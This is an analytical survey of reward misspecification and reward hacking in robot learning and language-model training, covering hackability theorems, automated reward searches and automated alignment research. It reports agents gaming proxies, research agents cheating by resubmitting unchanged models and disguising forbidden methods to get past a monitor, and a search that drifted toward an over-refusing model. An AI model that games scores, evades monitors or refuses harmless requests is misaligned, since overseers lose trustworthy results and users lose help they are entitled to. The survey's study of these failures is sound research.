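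Let $\hat F$ be a policy's average score in a test, $F$ the average it would get over endless episodes, and $V$ the value that the designer would give its behaviour on the same scale. The error of the test is

$$\hat F-V=(\hat F-F)+(F-V).$$

The difference $\hat F-F$ comes from chance and selection, and testing on new episodes shrinks it. The difference $F-V$ is the misspecification, which does not depend on the number of episodes, so a bigger test only measures $F$ more precisely.

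Suppose the warehouse robot never enters a circle but hits somebody in the aisles in one episode out of 200. In 3,000 held-out episodes it would hit about 15 people, and the test would record zero violations. By the rule of three, an engineer could correctly conclude that the robot enters circles in at most 0.1% of episodes.

To find the fault, the engineer needs a different measure, which may work even on the old episodes.

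| Test | Can reveal overfitting | Can reveal misspecification |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes, same score | yes | no |
| New learner, floor or robot, same score | yes | no |
| Old episodes, different measure | no | yes, if the measure covers what the score omits |
| People watching videos of old episodes | no | yes, if the fault is visible |
| Records of harm in real use | yes | yes, but only after the harm |

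### Hackable pairs

Researchers speak of reward hacking when an agent raises a proxy and the outcome that the designer wanted gets worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take a proxy reward $R_1$, a true reward $R_2$, a fixed environment and a set of policies $\Pi$. The two rewards are hackable if $\Pi$ contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

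$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is hackable, relative to the true reward, if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans some combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never scores a worse combination above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Rewarding all rooms equally can also be harmless or harmful, depending on their true values. A reward of 1 per room works if the attic, bedroom and kitchen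 are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

The proxy in this example is no longer safe once the robot can randomise its choices. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5. Its proxy value is 0.5 and its true value is 1.5. A policy that cleans only the attic has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 1. Switching from the first policy to the second doubles the proxy value but reduces the true value by a third.

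Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. A useful proxy is therefore unhackable only if it already ranks every policy correctly.

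The reason is geometric. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. A policy's value is linear in these visit counts:

$$J_i(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R_i(s,a)\,\mu_\pi(s,a).$$

Picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Each reward then has a direction in which its value rises fastest, given how the environment lets the counts vary. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for these directions and $\theta$ for the angle between them, and take a small step along

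$$v=\frac{r_1}{|r_1|}-\frac{r_2}{|r_2|}.$$

The step changes $J_1$ in proportion to $|r_1|(1-\cos\theta)$ and $J_2$ in proportion to $-|r_2|(1-\cos\theta)$. So $J_1$ rises and $J_2$ falls unless $\theta=0$, when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

The argument requires only that a policy can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set, so it also covers many smaller sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that it applies to all policies within some margin $\varepsilon>0$ of the best possible value, and to all policies that act almost deterministically, so ruling out bad or very random policies does not avoid the problem.

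A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the theorem also covers safety costs, provided the harm can be expressed as a number for each step. Unless the benchmark cost ranks every policy exactly as the harm does, some policy will have a lower benchmark cost than another but do more harm.

### What the theorem leaves open

For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The result fails, for example, with only two policies, whose visit counts always lie on one line. If the true reward ranks one above the other, a non-trivial proxy either gives the same ranking, which makes it equivalent, or reverses it, which makes it hackable.

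AutoCost's search compared 700 trained agents, which is a finite set, so the impossibility theorem does not prove that its benchmark cost misranked any of them. The theorem for finite sets does not rule out misranking either, because it guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, not that the benchmark cost is one.

All policies with zero violation have the same benchmark cost, so the cost is trivial within that group, and a trivial cost is never hackable. But AutoCost then ranks these policies by reward, and reward and harm can easily form a hackable pair.

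Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a tiny reversal as much as a disaster. It also counts a policy with a poor proxy score and a very high true one, though an optimiser would be unlikely to find such a policy. They give the example that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. Hackability also does not guarantee that hacking will happen. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive and argues for a threshold, so that hacking has occurred only if the true reward falls below it.

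The theorem shows that a simplified score is not necessarily safe to optimise just because it roughly matches the intended goal. It does not predict whether optimising a particular score will lead to unsafe behaviour.

### Small errors and large reversals

A designer might still hope that a proxy with a small average error causes only small mistakes. But an average error depends on the states it covers. Let $c$ be the benchmark cost and $h$ the true harm per step, let $d_0(s)$ be the share of steps that the policies used to check the proxy spend in state $s$, and let $d_\pi(s)$ be the same share for the optimised policy. Then

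$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,|c(s)-h(s)|\;\le\;\Big(\max_s\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_0(s)}\Big)\sum_s d_0(s)\,|c(s)-h(s)|.$$

Suppose the checked robots spend one step in 1,000 in a gap between two shelves, where the harm is 1 but the benchmark cost is 0. If harm and cost agree everywhere else, the average error is only 0.001. But if the gap is a shortcut, an optimised robot may spend three steps in ten there, and its average error is then 0.3.

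The simulator can be wrong as well as the score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward fixed and compares two versions of how the environment responds to actions, such as a simulator and the real world. The pair is exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another in the simulator but a lower value in reality. On any set of policies with room for small changes in every direction, every non-trivial pair is exploitable unless both versions rank the policies identically. The straight-line argument above does not work here because a policy's value is not linear in the environment's transition probabilities, so the proof compares the slopes of the two value functions. A finite set of policies also no longer guarantees that an unexploitable pair exists.

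The paper also gives a bound on how serious the reversals can be. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two versions assign to any outcome of any action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The two versions never disagree about a pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

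At $\gamma=0.99$ the highest possible return is 100. The simulator's probabilities must be right to within about 0.11% to rule out reversals of more than 10, and to within about 0.01% to rule out reversals of more than 1. The bound is tight, so weaker conditions would not be enough in general.

Under this measure, even a tiny simulator error can count as the maximum error. If a simulator always places the robot a millimetre from its true position, and the states are fine enough to distinguish the two positions, $\delta$ is 1 and the bound is almost useless. The theory also assumes finitely many states. Its main practical lesson is probably that a small error at each step can add up to a large error in the ranking when the task is long.

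### Stronger agents, worse outcomes

By 2022, researchers had many anecdotes about reward hacking but had done little systematic study of it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments and trained agents of different strength on each. They varied strength mainly by changing the number of parameters in the policy network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

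| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | no | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for lane changes | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed in place of commute time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | yes | yes |
| Epidemic policy | too little weight on health | no | no |
| Epidemic policy | no political cost | yes | yes |
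| Atari Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | no | no |
| Atari Riverraid | a penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Blood glucose | health risk in place of the cost of treatment | yes | no |

In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a motorway full of simulated human drivers. The designer wants short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that the motorway traffic didn't have to make room. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never completed its commute.

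Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change of behaviour a phase transition. Below a certain network size the proxy caused no trouble, but above it the true reward dropped sharply. An engineer extrapolating from the smaller networks would have expected the larger ones to be fine. Training length also mattered. In Riverraid, giving too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as the networks grew, but longer training under such a proxy lowered the true reward after a good start.

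An agent can hack a proxy even when the proxy is positively correlated with the true reward. Over 30 episodes per trained agent, the two were positively correlated in most settings, including some where the agent had hacked the proxy. The correlation was negative only in the merging task with average speed as the proxy. Checking that good scores and good outcomes go together across a policy's episodes would therefore have missed several failures.

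They also tried to detect the failures without using the true reward, by measuring how much an agent's actions differed from those of a trusted, smaller policy. Each of the three detectors they tabulate did well on some tasks but scored below 60% on at least one, where guessing would score 50%.

Pan and colleagues used networks that were tiny by current standards. They also made the proxies faulty on purpose, so the five failures out of nine don't show how often proxies fail in practice. One of the "true" rewards is debatable. In the glucose task, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk, and the true reward fell only because they used more insulin, which made the treatment more expensive. The merging-car result is more useful for judging searched cost functions. A cost function that keeps a robot safe may stop doing so when someone trains a larger policy with it, and the score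 used to select that function might rise.

### A robot that ran only in simulation

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, adapted the Eureka search to robots that have to work outside the simulator. In one task, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog has to run forward at 2 metres per second. The search scores each simulated step by how close the robot's speed $v$ is to the target:

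$$\exp\!\big(-(v-2)^2/0.25\big).$$

A robot can often raise its simulated score by over-exerting its motors or moving unnaturally. A reward that penalises high motor torque discourages this, so the policy trained on it scores lower and the search tends to discard that reward. The search therefore tends to select against safety terms, even though nobody objects to them.

The researchers' remedy is to tell the language model what safe running looks like. The prompt specifies a steady torso at a height of 0.34 metres, an upright posture, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits. To test the instruction, the researchers ran the search with and without it and tried the resulting policies on the real robot.

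| Safety instruction | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| no | 1.83 | 0.00 |

Without the instruction, the simulated robot ran with three feet and its hip dragging on the ground, and the real one fell on its face at the starting line. A step at a steady 1.83 metres per second scores about 0.89, compared with 0.70 at 1.70 metres per second, so a search choosing between these two policies by its own score would have picked the one that made the real robot fall.

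The two reward programs help explain the difference. The one written without the instruction adds a bonus for speed to penalties for jerky actions and rotation. It contains some generic safety terms, but none for torso height or joint limits, so it does not directly penalise a dragging hip. The other program multiplies five factors, for speed, height, posture, joint limits and smoothness. A product is hard to exploit in this way because a very low value for any one factor makes the whole reward small, however fast the robot runs.

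The comparison involves only one final reward per condition, with a few training runs each, so the exact speeds matter less than the robot's inability to move at all. The failure was partly overfitting to the simulator, since the robot's speed did not carry over to a new environment, and partly misspecification, since the score did not account for the bad gait already present in simulation. Testing on new episodes in the same simulator would not have revealed either problem.

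The instruction changes which rewards the language model proposes, but the search still ranks them by speed alone. If some proposals have weaker safety terms, the ranking will tend to favour them. Five rounds of search may be too few for this to matter much, but a longer search would select more strongly against any safety gained from the instruction.

A reward with sensible safety terms was not enough by itself either. Ma and colleagues also train their policies under randomly varied physics, such as different friction and motor strength, and have the language model choose the ranges. When the model chose ranges using information from earlier simulations, the real robot averaged 1.66 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for a configuration designed by people. With the same reward but ranges chosen without that information, 15 of 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously on the real robot,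 often tripping its motor protection.

### Watching the winners

High-scoring policies may also behave strangely in ordinary simulated benchmarks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a small study in which two of its authors watched videos of policies from searches with language models. They rated 257 clips for completion (whether the robot did the task) and most of them also for naturalness (whether it did the task the way the rater expected). They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew what the study was for.

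The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The last column is the rank correlation between the two.

| Benchmark | Robot | Clips | Average score | Average rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | arm handling objects | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | simple bodies | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | arm helping a patient | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
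| HumanoidBench | walking or crawling humanoid | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The low correlations for Assistax and HumanoidBench have different causes. In Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the raters often could not tell from the camera's distance whether the tool was touching its target, so the error may be in their ratings rather than the score. In HumanoidBench, the raters were much stricter than the benchmark. It rewards being upright and moving forward, but they did not regard what they saw as walking or crawling.

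Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% on the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot can therefore score well on this benchmark without walking or crawling as a person would. However, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoids were the lowest possible, whatever the policy's score, so there were hardly any good gaits for the searches to make worse.

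To check whether this was a quirk of the learners, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the learned policies. The fault is therefore in the benchmark's reward, and a better learner would not correct it.

The worst behaviour came from a simulated robot arm that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, which is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

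### Unnatural and unsafe

Most of these cases are evidence about style rather than safety. A humanoid that hops backwards across an empty floor, for example, hurts nobody. Naturalness also depends on what the rater expects, and the two raters agreed on it much less than on completion, with a correlation of 0.54 compared with 0.83. Of the 75 clips with high completion ratings, only 11 had low ratings for naturalness.

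Strange movement can still be a useful warning. The running robot's dragging hip was visible in simulation, and anyone who watched the video would have had good reason to keep the policy off the real robot. But some unsafe behaviour isn't visible. An arm may move smoothly and hold a plausible pose while pressing far too hard.

The BIRD study's only evidence about physical harm to a person is one policy and one peak force, from a simulator whose contact forces may not be accurate. More such policies wouldn't be surprising, because the searches did not select against high forces that the score tolerated, but two raters and one bad arm are too little evidence to estimate how common they are.

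### Would better benchmarks cure this?

There is a good case that these are all bad scores and that somebody should write better ones, because the main score left out information that was available. A simulator can easily compute contact force and motor torque, and a limit on force would have ruled out the policy that hurt the patient. Assistax even includes a second reward, based on human preferences, under which that policy scored poorly.

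The nine proxies that Pan and colleagues built also partly support the reply. Four measured the right things with the wrong weights, and the true reward fell for only one of them. The other five measured the wrong thing or measured it in too few places, and the true reward fell for four of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that a benchmark designer gains a lot by including the important quantities in the score, even with rough weights.

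It is hard to know what to add to the score. Force is an obvious omission now that it has harmed a simulated patient. The cleaning robot example suggests a rule of thumb that Skalse and colleagues state informally: a score can leave out details as long as all of them together matter less than any single detail it includes. Designers can often meet that standard for style, but it is much harder to meet for safety, because one omitted event, such as a crushed arm, can matter more than everything in the score.

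A better benchmark is still a proxy with its own omissions. It is worth having because fewer and smaller omissions should mean less harm. But the human-preference reward in Assistax could expose the bad policy partly because no search had used it to score candidates. If the next search ranks candidates by that reward, researchers will need another measure to check the winners.

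## Searching for training signals for language models

The two loops also work when the agent is a language model. The state is the text so far, an action is the next piece of text, and an episode is a complete answer or, for a model that uses tools, a series of steps. A common learner is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several outputs for the same task, scores each with the reward function, and makes the outputs that score above the group's average more likely. As with robots, a reward given only for a correct final result is often too sparse to learn from.

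### A proposer that learns

In a Eureka search, the results change the language model's prompt but never its weights. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, train the proposer as well. In their system, DERL, a small language model with half a billion parameters writes reward formulas out of a few ready-made checks, called primitives. For household tasks in a text-based simulator, $g_1$ is 1 if the agent completes the task, and $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$ are rule-based scores for the first, middle and last third of its steps. One possible formula is

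$$R=g_1+\frac{g_2\,g_3}{2}-\frac{g_4}{3}.$$

A successful run with step scores of 0.5, 1 and 0 earns 1.25.

The proposer writes a batch of formulas, eight in the runs that Cheng and colleagues analyse. Each formula $\phi_i$ trains its own policy on 80% of the training tasks. The policy's success rate $v_i$ on the other 20% then becomes the proposer's own reward, and GRPO updates the proposer with

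$$A_i=\frac{v_i-\bar v}{\sigma_v},$$

where $\bar v$ and $\sigma_v$ are the mean and standard deviation of the batch. Formulas with a positive $A_i$ become more likely in the next batch. LIRPG had to differentiate through the learner's update, but DERL needs only the final scores, as an evolutionary search does. It therefore needs many training runs: 16 batches of eight come to 128.

After the search, Cheng and colleagues train a new policy on all the training tasks under the best formula and test it on tasks the search never used. A variant, DERL-full, carries the best policy of each round into the next, so its final policy has been trained under a sequence of formulas. The table shows success rates in the household simulator and in a simulator of school science experiments. RLVMR is an earlier method with a hand-designed reward for each step.

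| Reward | Household, familiar task types | Household, new task types | Science, familiar task types | Science, new task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 71.1% | 29.7% | 13.7% | 10.9% |
| Average of the primitives | 85.4% | 30.5% | 31.3% | 18.0% |
| RLVMR | 87.9% | 56.3% | 34.4% | 26.5% |
| DERL | 89.1% | 65.0% | 43.0% | 30.1% |
| DERL-full | 88.3% | 76.4% | 95.3% | 31.3% |

DERL's advantage over the plain average is largest on new household tasks, so the search did more than fit its training tasks. Its jump to 95.3% on familiar science tasks is less impressive because hardly any of the gain carried over to new ones.

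Gains in mathematics were smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, DERL's best formula gave 79.2% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for a search with GPT-4o as a fixed proposer, 76.5% for random search, and 75.8% for a reward for correct answers alone. When Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign of the check for correct formatting, the proposer learned to give it a negative weight. It could do this because the outer score was right, which is also why BARFI could turn a bad hint into a penalty. A correct answer is very close to what the designer of a mathematics model wants, which is seldom true of a safety score.

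### Ranking candidates on the test set

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) used the same questions for validation and final testing, whereas DERL keeps the two separate. In each of five rounds, the language model Kimi K2 wrote ten reward functions in Python. The search program trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 steps with each function, alongside three fixed rewards for formatting and correct answers. It ranked the functions by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, and included the ranking in Kimi's next prompt. Ahmadi and colleagues then combined the top rewards into seven ensembles and scored them on the same questions.

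Training with only the fixed rewards gave an F1 of 0.609. The best single candidate reached 0.787 and the best ensemble 0.795, a gain of 0.19. The search used these same scores to select the best candidates and ensemble, so they are probably too high. If all 50 candidates were equally good, with a true accuracy near the best ensemble's 66%, luck alone would put the top one about three percentage points ahead. That is much less than the reported gain, so most of the gain is probably real. However, feedback from the test questions also steered the later rounds, and the published confidence interval of 0.756 to 0.832 accounts for neither effect. Retraining the best ensemble with three random seeds gave 0.785, which makes a lucky training run unlikely but doesn't correct for selecting on the test questions. Setting aside some of GSM8K's 7,473 training questions for the ranking would have avoided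 the problem.

Ahmadi and colleagues also trained a model on five randomly drawn rewards, and its F1 fell to 0.047. They attribute the gain to the ranked feedback. The result does show that choosing among the candidates matters, since some combinations ruin the training, but it doesn't establish that Kimi wrote better rewards because it saw the rankings. The average F1 per round rose only from 0.596 to 0.632, and 0.596 is below the score for the fixed rewards alone.

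### A cost learned from people's choices

A program can check a sum, but nobody has written one that reliably checks whether an answer is harmful, so researchers learn the cost from people's judgements. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) already trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and Dai and colleagues' safe RLHF adds a cost model. As *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) describes, annotators see two responses to a prompt and decide which is less safe. Researchers then use the Bradley–Terry formula from the racing-game search to fit a cost model $c(x,y)$ to these choices, where $y$ is a response to a prompt $x$.

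Ideally every response would have a cost of zero or less. Du and colleagues note that this is hard to achieve with a neural network, so safe RLHF limits the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le 0.$$

The KL term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the policy for moving away from its initial model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training uses PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, as in PPO-Lagrangian.

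This cost can be negative, so safe responses can offset a harmful one even when the limit is zero, as with the signed distance cost that He and colleagues tried. The annotators' comparisons also determine only the differences between costs. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well, but it would change which policies meet the limit. Setting the zero point therefore requires other information, such as labels that mark single responses as safe or unsafe.

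Researchers fit a learned cost to human judgements before any policy trains under it, and they can check it against new judgements. AutoCost's network can't be checked this way, because the search chose it only for the policies it produced. Like the benchmark cost, a learned cost defines harm for the learner, whereas a searched cost helps the learner satisfy a definition that already exists. An engineer could combine the two by using the learned cost as the search's fitness score, but the search could then favour policies whose harmful answers the cost model wrongly rates as safe.

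### Evolving actions, with a model as judge

LLM-based Constraint Optimization (Wan, Chen and colleagues, *LCO*, 2026) searches while the agent is working, without training a model. It is designed to prevent in-context reward hacking, where a language model that keeps revising its output in response to feedback can get better at its task but less safe. In earlier experiments, a GPT-4 agent that was trying to make tweets more engaging also made them more toxic.

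LCO first has the agent's model list three to five safety constraints for the task. It then samples several candidate actions and scores each for safety. Perspective API, which rates toxicity automatically, scores tweets, and GPT-4o scores actions in tasks with tools such as file systems. The agent's model then merges the best candidates and rewrites the worst, and GPT-4o picks one from the enlarged pool. If every candidate breaks the constraints, the agent stops.

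With GPT-4 as the agent, toxicity rose during 76% of the tweet runs without LCO and 37% with it. In the tool tasks, the rate of unsafe behaviour was 22.22% without LCO. With LCO, it was 6.99% in the main results but 0.69% in the comparison of LCO's components, and Wan and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. For two of the four models, simply prompting them to put safety ahead of the task limited toxicity better than LCO did.

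GPT-4o's safety judgements agreed with people's in 92.5% of cases, but its usefulness as a judge depends heavily on whether its errors coincide with the agent's. Suppose an agent would do something harmful in 20 tasks out of 100, and the judge misses one harmful action in ten at random. Two harmful actions then get through. But if ten of the 20 come from a mistake that the judge shares, such as taking a folder of legal records for old backups, all ten get through, along with one of the others. If deleting the folder also finishes the task faster, a search for safe and effective actions will tend to select the deletion.

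The published results might not reveal such a failure, because GPT-4 counted the unsafe actions. When the agent was also an OpenAI model, the agent, judge and counter were all closely related. LCO also lowered the measured rate for Qwen and Llama agents, whose blind spots may overlap less with GPT-4o's, but the judge and counter were still OpenAI models. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that using models to evaluate other models adds uncertainty unless people or task results anchor the judgements.

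### AI agents that look for safer training methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built a much more careful search. AI agents looked for whole training methods, including the objective and the data, that would reduce one of ten failures in a language model. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), jailbreaks, and prompt injection (following instructions hidden in the material being processed). For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose a small open model that clearly showed it and three to five benchmarks to measure it.

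Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote a short paper on a new method, and submitted its code. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, rejected code that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. The method then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result. If $s_b$ is the trained model's score on benchmark $b$ and $s_b^0$ the untrained model's, with 1 as a perfect score, the fitness over $B$ benchmarks is

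$$F=\Big(\prod_{b=1}^{B}\frac{s_b-s_b^0}{1-s_b^0}\Big)^{1/B}.$$

Each fraction is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed. Because the fractions are multiplied, a method that leaves the score on one benchmark unchanged gets zero overall. The program also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

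The agents proposed 1,601 methods. By this measure, the best ones Chen and colleagues report closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap, with 82% for deception.

### Agents against researchers

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and the search took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

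The human researchers could not run or revise their ideas, while the agents' winning idea was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. Anthropic's summary for a wider audience, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, is less careful. It reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers 20%, but the paper compares the agents' best ideas with the average human one. The best human proposal for deception had the same core idea as the agents' winner, which was to train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it.

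In a better-matched experiment, 30 searches started from a human proposal and 30 started without one, and both groups did about equally well. The human ideas were apparently no worse as starting points than the agents' own, so the agents' advantage came mostly from being able to test ideas repeatedly and measure the results.

### Tests the agents had not seen

For every failure, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. They then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods and tested the chosen ones on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where the improvement persisted. Finally, they tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents situations that might provoke the failure and another rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The methods,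 which had been selected without using Petri, improved the rating for almost every failure and conversation length.

None of the searches for a robot's reward or cost described so far passed as many independent tests as this one. Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one benchmark for prompt injection, the winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third. Searches on single jailbreak benchmarks failed in much the same way, and AutoCost also had only one safety measure.

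Even with several benchmarks, a higher score meant a safer model only up to a point. Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods from different parts of the ranking and got these average ratings for two failures.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
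| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement comes in the lower half of the ranking. Four methods per failure are too few to tell whether the improvement stops above that point or only slows down. For deception, the winning method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, yet its Petri rating was still in the upper half of the scale.

The check on general abilities was also fairly loose. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten winning models, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The models still passed because the test was too small to distinguish such a drop from chance.

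In another experiment, 12 agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harm at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, this time using Petri to score the search. The best accepted version scored 21.6. Another version scored 48.0 but failed a separate check because it refused harmless requests more often than the original model did. Of 73 rejected versions, 69 failed that check. Chen and colleagues had foreseen this shortcut and measured it. Otherwise, the search would have returned an over-cautious model with more than twice the score of the best accepted version.

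### What "well-characterized" excludes

Another version of the paper is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The title with "well-characterized" is more accurate, because the study's design excluded many failures that people worry about.

Rare failures are one example. The untrained model had to score below 0.9 on every benchmark, so that there was room for improvement. A model that does something disastrous in one conversation out of 10,000 would score almost perfectly and be excluded from the study. The benchmarks had about 200 test examples on average, so even a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%.

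The range of causes was narrow too. Chen and colleagues distinguish a model that lies under pressure from one that lies because somebody told it to, and they required the held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the others. The results are good evidence that a fix for lying under pressure works in new situations of that kind, but they provide no evidence about lying on instruction. The study also could not test for failures that appear only after days of independent work, since each method had half an hour of training and a quick evaluation.

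*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent tries to deceive them. Some errors go unnoticed on tasks that are hard to check, and the paper points out that research agents make correlated errors because they share weights, training and data. Several studies that agree may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

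Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly to avoid this danger. Their argument is convincing for those failures, because persuasive writing is less likely to sway the score on a benchmark fixed in advance than a reviewer's judgement. But someone still has to decide whether the benchmark measures the right thing. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark before accepting it. That may be enough for jailbreaks, where a harmful answer is usually easy to recognise, but checking a benchmark for a subtle failure would be much harder. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three automated alignment projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that the metrics the agents improved often didn't capture the intent of the task.

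The agents in Chen and colleagues' study sometimes cheated as well. Automatic checks of all 1,601 attempts confirmed cheating in 39. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, and in some they disguised a forbidden method to get it past the monitor. None of the 39 became a reported result. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspected case, so the count would miss any cheating that it mistook for legitimate work.

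In the experiment closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. In about 60 hours it found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training. But the search and the final comparison both relied on Petri scores, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains from any of their methods would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

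## Safeguards for a searched cost

Some safeguards for a searched cost correct for luck in the search. Others limit what the cost can change or check it against information the search did not use. No single safeguard deals well with both overfitting and misspecification.

### A bar that counts the candidates

One safeguard is to require a better winning score as the search tries more candidates. Financial analysts have long used such corrections, because anyone who tests 100 trading strategies on the same past prices will probably find one that looks profitable by luck. They normally apply the correction after the search has ended. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, applied it during an automated search to determine which candidates could be accepted.

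In these experiments a language model proposed up to about 100 strategies per run. Each strategy's score was its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of the returns. After $N$ candidates whose scores have variance $V$, a new candidate had to beat the bar

$$B=\sqrt{V}\,K(N),\qquad K(N)\approx\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

The bar is an estimate of the best score that $N$ worthless candidates would produce by luck alone. It rises with $N$ and the spread of the candidates' scores.

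Of 37 runs with the bar, 36 ended without an accepted strategy, while all 16 runs without it reported one. The refusals look reasonable, because on later prices the 95% confidence interval for every selected strategy included zero. But the experiment included no strategy known to be good, so it can't show how often the bar would reject a real improvement.

The bar also has a flaw, which Gençay derived mathematically. Suppose a new candidate scores exactly the average. The sum of squared deviations stays the same while the number of candidates grows, so $\sqrt V$ falls by a fraction of about $1/(2N)$. $K(N)$ rises by a fraction of only $1/(2N\ln N)$. The net effect is

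$$\Delta\log B\approx-\frac{1}{2N}\Big(1-\frac{1}{\ln N}\Big),$$

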